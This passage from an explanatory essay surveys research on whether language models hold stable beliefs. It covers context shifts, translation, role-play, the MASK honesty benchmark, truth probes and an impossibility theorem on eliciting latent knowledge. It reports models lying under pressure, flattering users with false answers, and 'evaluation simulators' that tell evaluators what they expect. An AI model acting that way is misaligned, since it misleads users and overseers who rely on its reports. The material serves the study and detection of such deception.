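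Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, examined a related problem with a game of twenty questions, in which the model has to keep to an object it has chosen but not named. They argue that current models often lack a stable internal state to anchor their answers in long conversations. A model that never settles on an object can still make the transcript look consistent by fitting each answer to the earlier ones. Similarly, a model in the caption test might choose a date afresh whenever it needs one.

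*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measured changes. The researchers recorded a model's answers, had it complete a long task, and asked the same questions again. In the debate tasks, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to help with a risky request. In the reading tasks, a model read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. In the research tasks, the model searched for material itself. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed.

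| Model | Debate | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The actions were mostly choices of a tool that implied a position. For example, booking a vegan restaurant might suggest support for veganism. These actions are closer to premise tests than the survey answers are, and the two often differed. After doing research, Grok 4 changed 10.8% of its stated positions but 24.7% of its actions. In longer attempts at persuasion, stated positions tended to change in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing throughout the conversation.

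The main results don't include how often answers change when nothing happens between the two questions. For the survey questions, the research column gives a partial baseline. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its positions after doing research, so sampling noise can hardly account for the 13.5% it changed after reading. The debates used other questions, so this reasoning doesn't apply to the 54.7% that changed after debate. The researchers also chose debate requests because the models disagreed about them, which makes changes more likely than on ordinary questions. Each model had to argue for an assigned side, so some of the later answers may reflect that role.

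It is unclear how much of the change after reading was a response to evidence. Geng and colleagues investigated this by hiding the sentences most relevant to each survey question. With 200 such sentences hidden, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90.0% of the cases they examined after reading conservative texts, about as often as with the full text. This figure is much higher than 27.2% because it covers only selected books and topics. The result suggests that a text's general outlook can change a model's position without any particular argument on the subject. Since length alone might have an effect, a fair control would be an unrelated text of the same length, such as a gardening manual.

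Earlier answers can also influence later ones. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, call a trait stationary if it stays the same over an interaction and reflective if it mirrors the model's previous behaviour. They found that truthfulness could be either, depending on the context. A tester should therefore check whether the model has already given false answers in the conversation, because these alone might make its next answer false.

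Some claims should hold up better than others when the context changes. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how coherently models answered questions closely related to a fact. The more coherent those answers were, the less the context interfered with the model's answer about the fact itself. A tester can therefore use the related questions from the search for contradictions to help decide which claims most need testing in several contexts.

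### Differences between languages

A model might give English and Spanish speakers different answers to the same question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite research in which translation changed or even reversed models' moral judgments. Unlike most other changes of context, changing the language also changes every word of the question, so controlling for meaning is more important.

A fluent translation can express a different proposition from the original. In Spanish, *billón* normally means a million million, so using it to translate "billion" in "The company earned 90 billion dollars" makes the claim a thousand times larger. A bilingual person should check each question, and the tester should compare dates and quantities in digits.

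The tester also needs to distinguish a conflicting belief from missing knowledge. Suppose the model dates the treaty to 1848 in 48 of 50 English conversations but only 20 of 50 Swahili ones. If the other 30 Swahili answers are spread over a dozen years, the model probably doesn't accept any date in Swahili. If all 30 give 1849, it may accept 1849 in some of those conversations, and a caption task in Swahili could show whether it relies on that date.

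If the model does well on questions in English but worse on the same questions in Swahili, asking it to translate each Swahili question into English before answering may remove the difference. That would suggest the model has the information but often fails to use it when the question is in Swahili. The extra step might help by itself, so the comparison also needs a version in which the model restates the question in Swahili before answering.

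On disputed subjects, a model may treat the language of a question as a clue about the user. A question in Spanish about who owns the Falkland Islands may suggest an Argentine user. To check for this, the tester can ask the question in English and mention that the user lives in Buenos Aires. If that changes the answer as much as Spanish does, the model is adapting to the user it assumes it has, and it may have the same facts available in both languages.

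### Claims made in character

A model that plays Aristotle will say that the sun goes round the earth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested how far a model accepts such claims rather than only saying them in character. They used 15 characters, ten of them historical figures and five general types from a period. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed. One of Darwin's was that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light.

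The researchers put one of these claims into the conversation as the model's own, then followed it with either a challenge ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B after two kinds of training. Light training used 300 sample answers in character. In deeper training, the model learned a written description of the character's voice and outlook, and then learned from descriptions of itself as that character.

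| Training | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper | 62.3% | 70.1% |

The lightly trained model took on the character convincingly and often stayed in character while withdrawing a claim. It still defended 64.9% of the statements that were true both then and now. Because the challenge mentioned experts, giving up a false claim was a reasonable response, so the second column is the better guide to whether the model accepted a claim. The lightly trained model relied on about a third of the character's false beliefs, so most of what it said in the role was performance. After deeper training it relied on most of them, so a tester could no longer assume that the role explained its claims.

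Some trained beliefs also persist outside the role in which a model acquired them. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models in one setting, where each played an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. In all 30 combinations of model and new setting, the belief still influenced the model's choices, at 44% to 88% of its original strength. Models trained to believe that they were incapable got as many questions right, when they had to answer, as those trained to believe the opposite. But if "I don't know" was an option, the models trained to believe they were incapable chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the others, on questions that both had answered correctly.

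The tester can check whether a role explains a claim by ending the role and asking again, for example with "Setting the story aside, what year did the countries sign the treaty?" A task whose result matters outside the story is a stronger test. If a model playing a confused historian dates the treaty to 1849 and also uses that date in the user's real bibliography, the role no longer explains the date.

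### What models say under pressure

Lies need a separate test, because a model that lies may accept the right answer throughout. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says when it has a reason to lie with what it says when it has none. The benchmark contains 1,500 examples, each built around a fact that a tester can check. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. The researchers also ask about the same fact neutrally, telling the model only that it is a helpful assistant, to find out what it believes.

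They ask the neutral question three times and, if the fact has a yes-or-no form, add two indirect questions. If the answers don't agree, they record that the model has no belief and don't count its statement under pressure as a lie. This check excludes many guesses. If a model guessed yes or no independently each time, its first three answers would agree 25% of the time, and all five would agree only about 6% of the time.

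Another language model converts each response into a definite position or marks it as evasive, and a program compares the positions. On 150 examples, the final labels matched the researchers' own 86.4% of the time. The table gives results for four of the models. "Neither" includes evasive answers, refusals and cases without a stable belief. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of lies among the clear cases.

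| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lies among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |

The benchmark's honesty score is the percentage of examples in which the model did not lie. The tiny Llama model scores highest of the four, mainly because it rarely gives a clear answer or has a stable belief to contradict. A reader raised this problem in an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* and proposed a score like the one in the last column, which puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead.

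Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with the honesty score at −0.60. The negative correlation weakened when the researchers excluded cases without a stable belief. In a post about the benchmark, they say they are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not confident that it gets worse.

Larger models also passed the consistency checks on their neutral answers more often. Ren and colleagues take this as support for the view that models have beliefs. But the questions are factual and larger models know more facts, so some of the improvement may come from knowing the answers. Tsujimura and colleagues tried to avoid this problem, and on their questions size alone did not help. The two tests also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from comparing them how much knowledge contributes.

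GPT-4o's lies were concentrated in particular situations, so sampling noise explains only part of the lying. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, the model lied at least once on 63.0% of the examples. If its chance of lying had been 44.5% in every run of every example, it would have lied at least once on more than 99% of them.

Ren and colleagues controlled for several other causes by leaving out obvious fiction, matters of opinion, and prompts that offered new evidence for the false claim. Some of the remaining examples are still debatable as lies. In one category, the user asks for disinformation, and about half of those prompts ask for it directly, according to Scale Labs, part of the company that built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety. A user who requests a false article isn't misled by it, although its readers would be. The model has done something harmful,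 but by the test used earlier for drafts, the claims in the article are the user's. The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary use, because contributors wrote the prompts to make an earlier group of models lie. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Whether a neutral prompt reveals what a model believes

MASK treats the answer to the neutral prompt as the model's belief. A critic could object that the neutral prompt is just another context. A model that says 1848 to a user who asks politely and 1849 when it speaks for a museum might accept a different date in each context. Calling the second answer a lie assumes that the first reveals what the model really accepts.

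The two answers conflict whichever one the model accepts, but the objection does affect whether "lie" is the right word. Ren and colleagues offer some support for the word by asking GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether its statement had been true. Its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. But the follow-up question is also a neutral prompt, so a critic could make the same objection to it. The result shows that GPT-4o's answers agree with each other when the pressure is removed.

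A test in the same context as the pressure would be more informative. Suppose the model works for a museum that has printed 10,000 brochures misdating a treaty to 1849, and its instructions tell it to protect the museum's reputation. When a visitor asks for the treaty's date, it answers 1849. The tester then adds a task in the same conversation that the visitor won't see, such as finding the original treaty in an archive that files documents by year. If the model looks under 1848, it has probably lied to the visitor. If it looks under 1849, it seems to accept that date while it works for the museum, even if it would have said 1848 to anyone else. Evidence from the same instance also usually predicts its responses better, which is another reason to run this test in the same conversation.

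Neutral answers can still be a useful starting point if they stay the same across many varied contexts that give the model no reason to lie. The tester could ask for the date as a teacher, a tourist and a programmer filling in a database. If the model answers 1848 each time and 1849 only when it has to defend the brochures, the pressure to defend them is the most likely cause of the change. This shows which answer the tester should expect by default, but it doesn't establish that 1848 is the model's one true belief. On Chalmers's view, there may be no single believer behind all the conversations.

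### When a difference is a fault

Suppose the controls have ruled out every other cause, and a model accepts p in one context and not-p in another. On Bratman's account, this can be rational. It is a fault, however, if the model has the same purpose and evidence in both contexts and nobody has signalled that either claim is a supposition.

A difference in purpose excuses a contradiction only if the purpose gives a reason to adopt the premise, as the trial did for the lawyer who accepted her client's innocence. A museum caption and an answer to a pupil both need the treaty's actual date, so a model that accepts 1848 for one and 1849 for the other has no such reason. A difference in stakes might justify looking up the date, but it can't justify accepting conflicting dates on the same evidence.

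The same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in English and Spanish, so a factual contradiction between the two is usually a fault. The moral dilemmas are less clear, because a change in narrator may count as evidence. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out what makes them look bad, so a model might reasonably trust a third-person account more. That could justify some of the 24.3% of verdicts that changed with the point of view, but not changes caused by moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt.

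A signal excuses a contradiction only if it reaches the person who would otherwise be misled. Everyone in court knows that the defence lawyer is arguing for one side. The museum visitor doesn't know that the model has instructions to protect the brochures, so the instructions explain the false date but don't excuse it. A user who asked for a confused historian knows how to interpret what the character says, but someone who receives the text later may not.

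In the invented caption experiment, the contradiction would be a fault if the model had really settled on 1849 in the 38 conversations where it relied on that date. The user wanted an accurate caption with or without the textbook, and nobody asked the model to suppose anything. The textbook was new evidence, but it was too weak to justify switching to 1849 if the model had been almost certain of 1848.

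## Looking for accepted propositions in the model's internal activations

In 49 of the invented caption conversations, the model dated the treaty to 1849 but wrote a caption that fitted 1848. A tester who can run the model on their own computer can look for more evidence in its activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's activations. Kumaran predicted abstention with probes, and Okcu and colleagues used them to estimate beliefs when measuring the belief–action gap. Researchers use truth probes to predict whether a statement is true, hoping to learn which statements the model takes to be true.

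### How to train a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and represents each token at each layer as a vector of 4,096 numbers. One of their datasets contains 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They put each statement through the model and recorded the vector **h** at the final full stop, since the last token can carry information from the whole sentence. They subtracted the average vector **m** and used 1,116 of the statements to find weights **w** for which

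P(true) = σ(**w** · (**h** − **m**)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

was close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. They then tested the probe on the other 478 statements, and repeated the procedure at every layer. Researchers call **w** a truth direction, because the probe's output depends only on how far the activation lies along it.

With 4,096 weights and 1,116 examples, a probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly even if they are random, so only its performance on new statements is informative. As a control, the tester can shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, and the AUROC on new statements should fall to about 0.5.

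A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with truth in the data. In *Rift* (2026), a probe on a small Qwen model distinguished lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 1.000, even when the training and test questions came from different subjects. However, each subject had only 12 facts, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers. A classifier given only the words would help to check for this, because if it does as well as the probe, the activations may add nothing. Testing the probe on statements about invented treaties would also help, because a probe that confidently classifies them as true is probably detecting plausibility.

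### Searching without labels

To label statements as true or false, people have to know the answers. Collin Burns and colleagues removed that requirement in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by relying on the fact that a proposition and its negation have opposite truth values. The tester turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Did the countries sign in 1848? Yes" and "Did the countries sign in 1848? No". They subtract the average activation for all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting which word is there. The probe gives the two texts the values *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

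L = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term is 0 when the two values add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The probe's answer to the question is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.85 in the first row. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ add up to 1, swapping them leaves L unchanged, so the tester needs another way to find out which end of the direction means "true".

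The more serious difficulty is that properties other than truth also give p and not-p opposite values. Herrmann and Levinstein mention being believed by most Westerners and being true in some other possible world. Being true according to the textbook is another. A probe that detected this last property would give the 1849 claim a high value and its negation a low one, and the probe's loss could be close to 0.

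### Why probes failed on negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested existing probes on negated sentences. Azaria and Mitchell had trained some of these probes on labelled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained "not". On a dataset of common facts, adding negations reduced these probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The method of Burns and colleagues also became less reliable when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences with negations.

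In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation, which Poulis and colleagues examined further. One part of the activation distinguishes true statements from false ones in the same way whether or not they contain "not", while another part distinguishes them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements. Suppose each part is a single number, as in the invented example below. A probe trained only on affirmative statements might use the score "first number + 2 × second number" and classify a statement as true if the score is above 0.

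| Statement | Truth | First number | Second number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The countries signed in 1848 | True | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| The countries signed in 1849 | False | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| The countries did not sign in 1849 | True | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| The countries did not sign in 1848 | False | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The probe gets both negated statements wrong. A probe trained on all four statements could rely on the first number and get them all right. The failure also disappears if the second number is small. If it were 0.5 or −0.5, and the probe weighted it by 0.5, the true negated statement would score 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

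Poulis and colleagues found this change across the layers of a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the part that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general part about 10%. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning that they almost always scored false statements above true ones. The two parts were about equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed. In the middle layers the general part was larger, and the same kind of probe worked on negated statements. A tester who examined only one layer could therefore conclude that the model represents truth in general or that it doesn't, depending on the layer.

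### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures with four criteria. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer | Use settled facts, such as the locations of cities |
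| Coherence | The readings fit together logically or obey the laws of probability, and don't change with wording | Compare a claim with its negation, its paraphrases and its conjunctions |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | Train the probe on cities and test it on dates |
| Use | The model uses the representation, in the way beliefs are used, to produce its output | Alter the representation and see whether the output changes to match |

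Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to explain part of a model's success. But accuracy can't be the whole test, since a probe should also detect the model's mistakes. If a model wrongly accepts that the countries signed in 1849, a probe that classifies this claim as false tracks the truth rather than what the model accepts. Herrmann and Levinstein treat true beliefs as a starting point, from which researchers can move on to false ones. Researchers can check a probe directly on a model with an implanted false fact, such as the baking temperature of 450°F, because premise tests have already shown that the model relies on that fact.

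Uniformity is mostly a practical requirement. A model might represent truth differently for each subject, and a tester would then not know which representation to check for a new question.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a rainy day. If a researcher pushes the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the direction and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation. The test can be hard to interpret because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. For example, an honest adviser and a deceiver both do better with true beliefs, but they give different advice.

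Of the four criteria, use bears most directly on acceptance, but a representation that the model uses may still be only a credence. The bridge example suggests how to tell the difference. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 for "the bridge is open", and the model's choices change when a researcher alters that value. If the model uses the value as a credence, it should skip the call when calling takes 5 minutes, because 0.9 is above the required 0.875. It should phone first when calling takes 1 minute, because the requirement rises to 0.975. A model that treats the bridge as open for that delivery would skip the call both times.

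### Whether truth directions hold across subjects and contexts

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested uniformity on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and judgements about ethical conduct. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others but mostly failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

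In one of these datasets, a user claims expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and gives an answer to a science or mathematics question. The researchers counted the model as lying if it switched from its original answer to the user's. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may sometimes have come to accept the user's answer. A truth probe should then classify the new answer as true, and the researchers would count this as a missed lie. A premise test after each change of answer would show which cases were lies.

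Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best probe for that dataset, so a shared direction exists, although training on a single subject may not find it. They conclude that models have some truth directions specific to one subject, some common to several and some common to all. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth were worse at detecting lies that flattered the user in the chat version of the 70B model (AUROC 0.62) than in the purely pretrained version (0.74).

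Poulis and colleagues found that truth was easy to read for single facts but hard when the model had to count or do several steps of arithmetic. A probe trained on statements about whether exactly two of two listed cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 when the list contained five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that, in small models, a single direction captured less of what a full probe could read when the model could produce fewer of the facts. A single-direction probe may therefore be least reliable for claims the model doesn't know well.

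Even a short instruction can change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new probe directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones in the early and middle layers. That doesn't by itself show that the probes measured different things. Suppose activations vary in two independent ways, with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, so they point in largely opposite directions. But their scores depend mostly on the first number, and the correlation between the scores is

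(100 − 9) / (100 + 9) ≈ 0.83.

Ying and colleagues used this kind of correlation, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity, to predict how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on another. It explained 98% of the variation, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The near-perfect fit is not very surprising, since a probe that gives almost the same scores as a successful one will also succeed. But Poulis and colleagues tested transfer directly and found that some probes trained without the instruction performed much worse with it.

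Schouten and colleagues, whose work Poulis and colleagues describe, found in 2025 that placing a premise before a statement can also shift a probe's reading for that statement. Such a shift can be accurate. If a model accepts 1849 only when the user mentions the textbook, a good probe should give different readings with and without the textbook. The tester has to separate a change in what the model accepts from a change in how its activations represent truth. One way is to add statements unrelated to the treaty, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia", to both contexts. If the probe separates the true ones from the false ones equally well in both, but its reading for 1849 rises when the textbook is present, the change is probably in what the model accepts about the treaty.

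### Contradictory statements as distinct from false ones

A false statement can still be coherent. "The countries signed in 1849" is false but could have been true, whereas "The countries both signed and did not sign in 1848" could not. If a model's activations contain a signal of incoherence that is separate from any signal of falsehood, it might help a tester find contradictions without comparing claims in pairs.

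*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) looked for such a signal in Gemma 3 4B. The study started with 17 cases, including a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and the sentence "This sentence is false". Each case also had three rewordings and a coherent counterpart, such as a square drawn inside a circle, for a total of 85 prompts. The model labelled each prompt coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It chose the expected label for 55.3% of the prompts and called 58 of them paradoxical, including half of the 24 contradictions.

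A probe did better than these labels might suggest on the simpler task of separating coherent statements from the rest. Lee kept all versions of a case in the same data split, so the test set contained no reworded training examples. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on coherent and on other statements, reached 0.79 at layer 18. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the prompt scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

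The experiment had no category for ordinary falsehoods, so it can't show whether falsehood and impossibility lie along different directions. A test of this would use coherent truths, coherent falsehoods and impossibilities on the same subjects, and check whether one probe can separate the truths from the falsehoods while another picks out the impossibilities. Lee wrote every coherent statement as a control for a puzzle, so the probe may have detected some difference between puzzles and controls that the checks on wording missed. Lee did not alter the activations, and draws no conclusion about whether the model uses the signal. Each contradiction was within a single statement, whereas a model's own contradictions are often spread over several claims or conversations.

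### The impossibility of eliciting latent knowledge

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that a large class of training methods can't guarantee that a model will report what it believes, so training may not remove the need for probes. They describe the model's situation with a causal influence diagram, which shows how facts, observations, answers and rewards affect one another. Some facts are latent, meaning developers can't observe them, so the reward can't depend on them directly.

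On their definition, an answer is truthful if it is correct and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. An agent with credences of 0.40 in 1848, 0.35 in 1849 and 0.25 in 1847 is honest if it answers "1848", though it thinks the answer is more likely wrong than right. An agent can therefore be honest in this sense without accepting its own answer.

Suppose developers train a model on historical dates by rewarding answers that match a textbook. The textbook is right about every date used in training but wrong about one treaty that training doesn't cover. One possible agent gives the date it considers most probable. Another, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, gives the date that would match the textbook. If both know the dates, they give the same answers and earn the same reward in training, but they give different dates for the treaty. A training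 method that selects agents only by their performance in training may therefore produce either one.

The theorem generalises this example. It applies when the reward follows the evaluator's best guess, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the method does not favour any agent over another if both are fully capable on the training questions. A second theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes in training follow a pattern that the agent can learn. In that case, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator rewards agents for matching its beliefs, just as the raters who got 50 of 1,000 questions wrong rewarded a model for matching theirs.

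Neither theorem shows that honest models are impossible. The first establishes that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. Actual training methods may also favour some successful agents over others, for example because of what the model learned in pretraining. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables and that questions about those variables are unambiguous. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make the problem harder.

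Developers can still reduce the risk by training on a wider range of questions and checking answers against better sources. Friedl and colleagues also suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, so that training doesn't rely on behaviour alone. But if developers use the same textbook to label a probe's training statements, it will be similarly unclear whether the probe detects "true" or "true according to the textbook", because the two agree on every example. Adding statements on which the textbook is wrong would separate them, provided that the model has learned the correct answers. Rewarding a model for its probe readings could also teach it to produce the right readings without becoming more honest.

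A tester who only wants to examine a finished model can set a task that needs the correct date, such as the archive search in the museum example. An evaluation simulator may use the correct date for that task even if it gives the textbook's date when asked.

### When a model's words and actions disagree

In the 49 conversations in which the model stated 1849 but wrote "two years", a probe could test both dates twice, just after the model's answer and just before the caption. If 1848 reads as true both times, the model probably stated 1849 without accepting it. If the reading changes from 1849 to 1848, the model may have settled on neither date. The caption is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

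The tester should first check the probe on conversations in which the model's words and actions agree, such as the 93 in which the model had no textbook, gave 1848 and relied on it. These conversations should also include some in which the model gave 1849 and relied on it, because otherwise a probe that always favoured 1848 would pass. If the probe's readings predict the captions in both groups, they are some evidence about the other conversations.

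A probe can read information that the model never uses. Suppose two of the numbers in a model's activations are always 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers use only the first. A probe that reads the second will be right every time, but changing that number won't affect the model's output. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B similarly represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain.

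Ying and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses directions in its activations by steering the model along them while it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Steering along directions specific to one subject raised the log ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 0.05 on average (about a 5% increase in the ratio). Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about a 7% decrease), so the general direction affected the output, but not in the way a belief should. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of the specific ones, one that a probe can read but the model doesn't use as a unit.

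In the treaty example, the tester could change the activations just before the caption so that the probe classifies 1849 as true and 1848 as false. If the captions then change from "two years" to "one year", while captions about other treaties stay the same, the model was probably using that representation as its premise. Adding a random vector of the same length instead would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. If the captions don't change, the probe may have found information about the date that the model wasn't using, and the captions remain the better evidence of which date it accepts.
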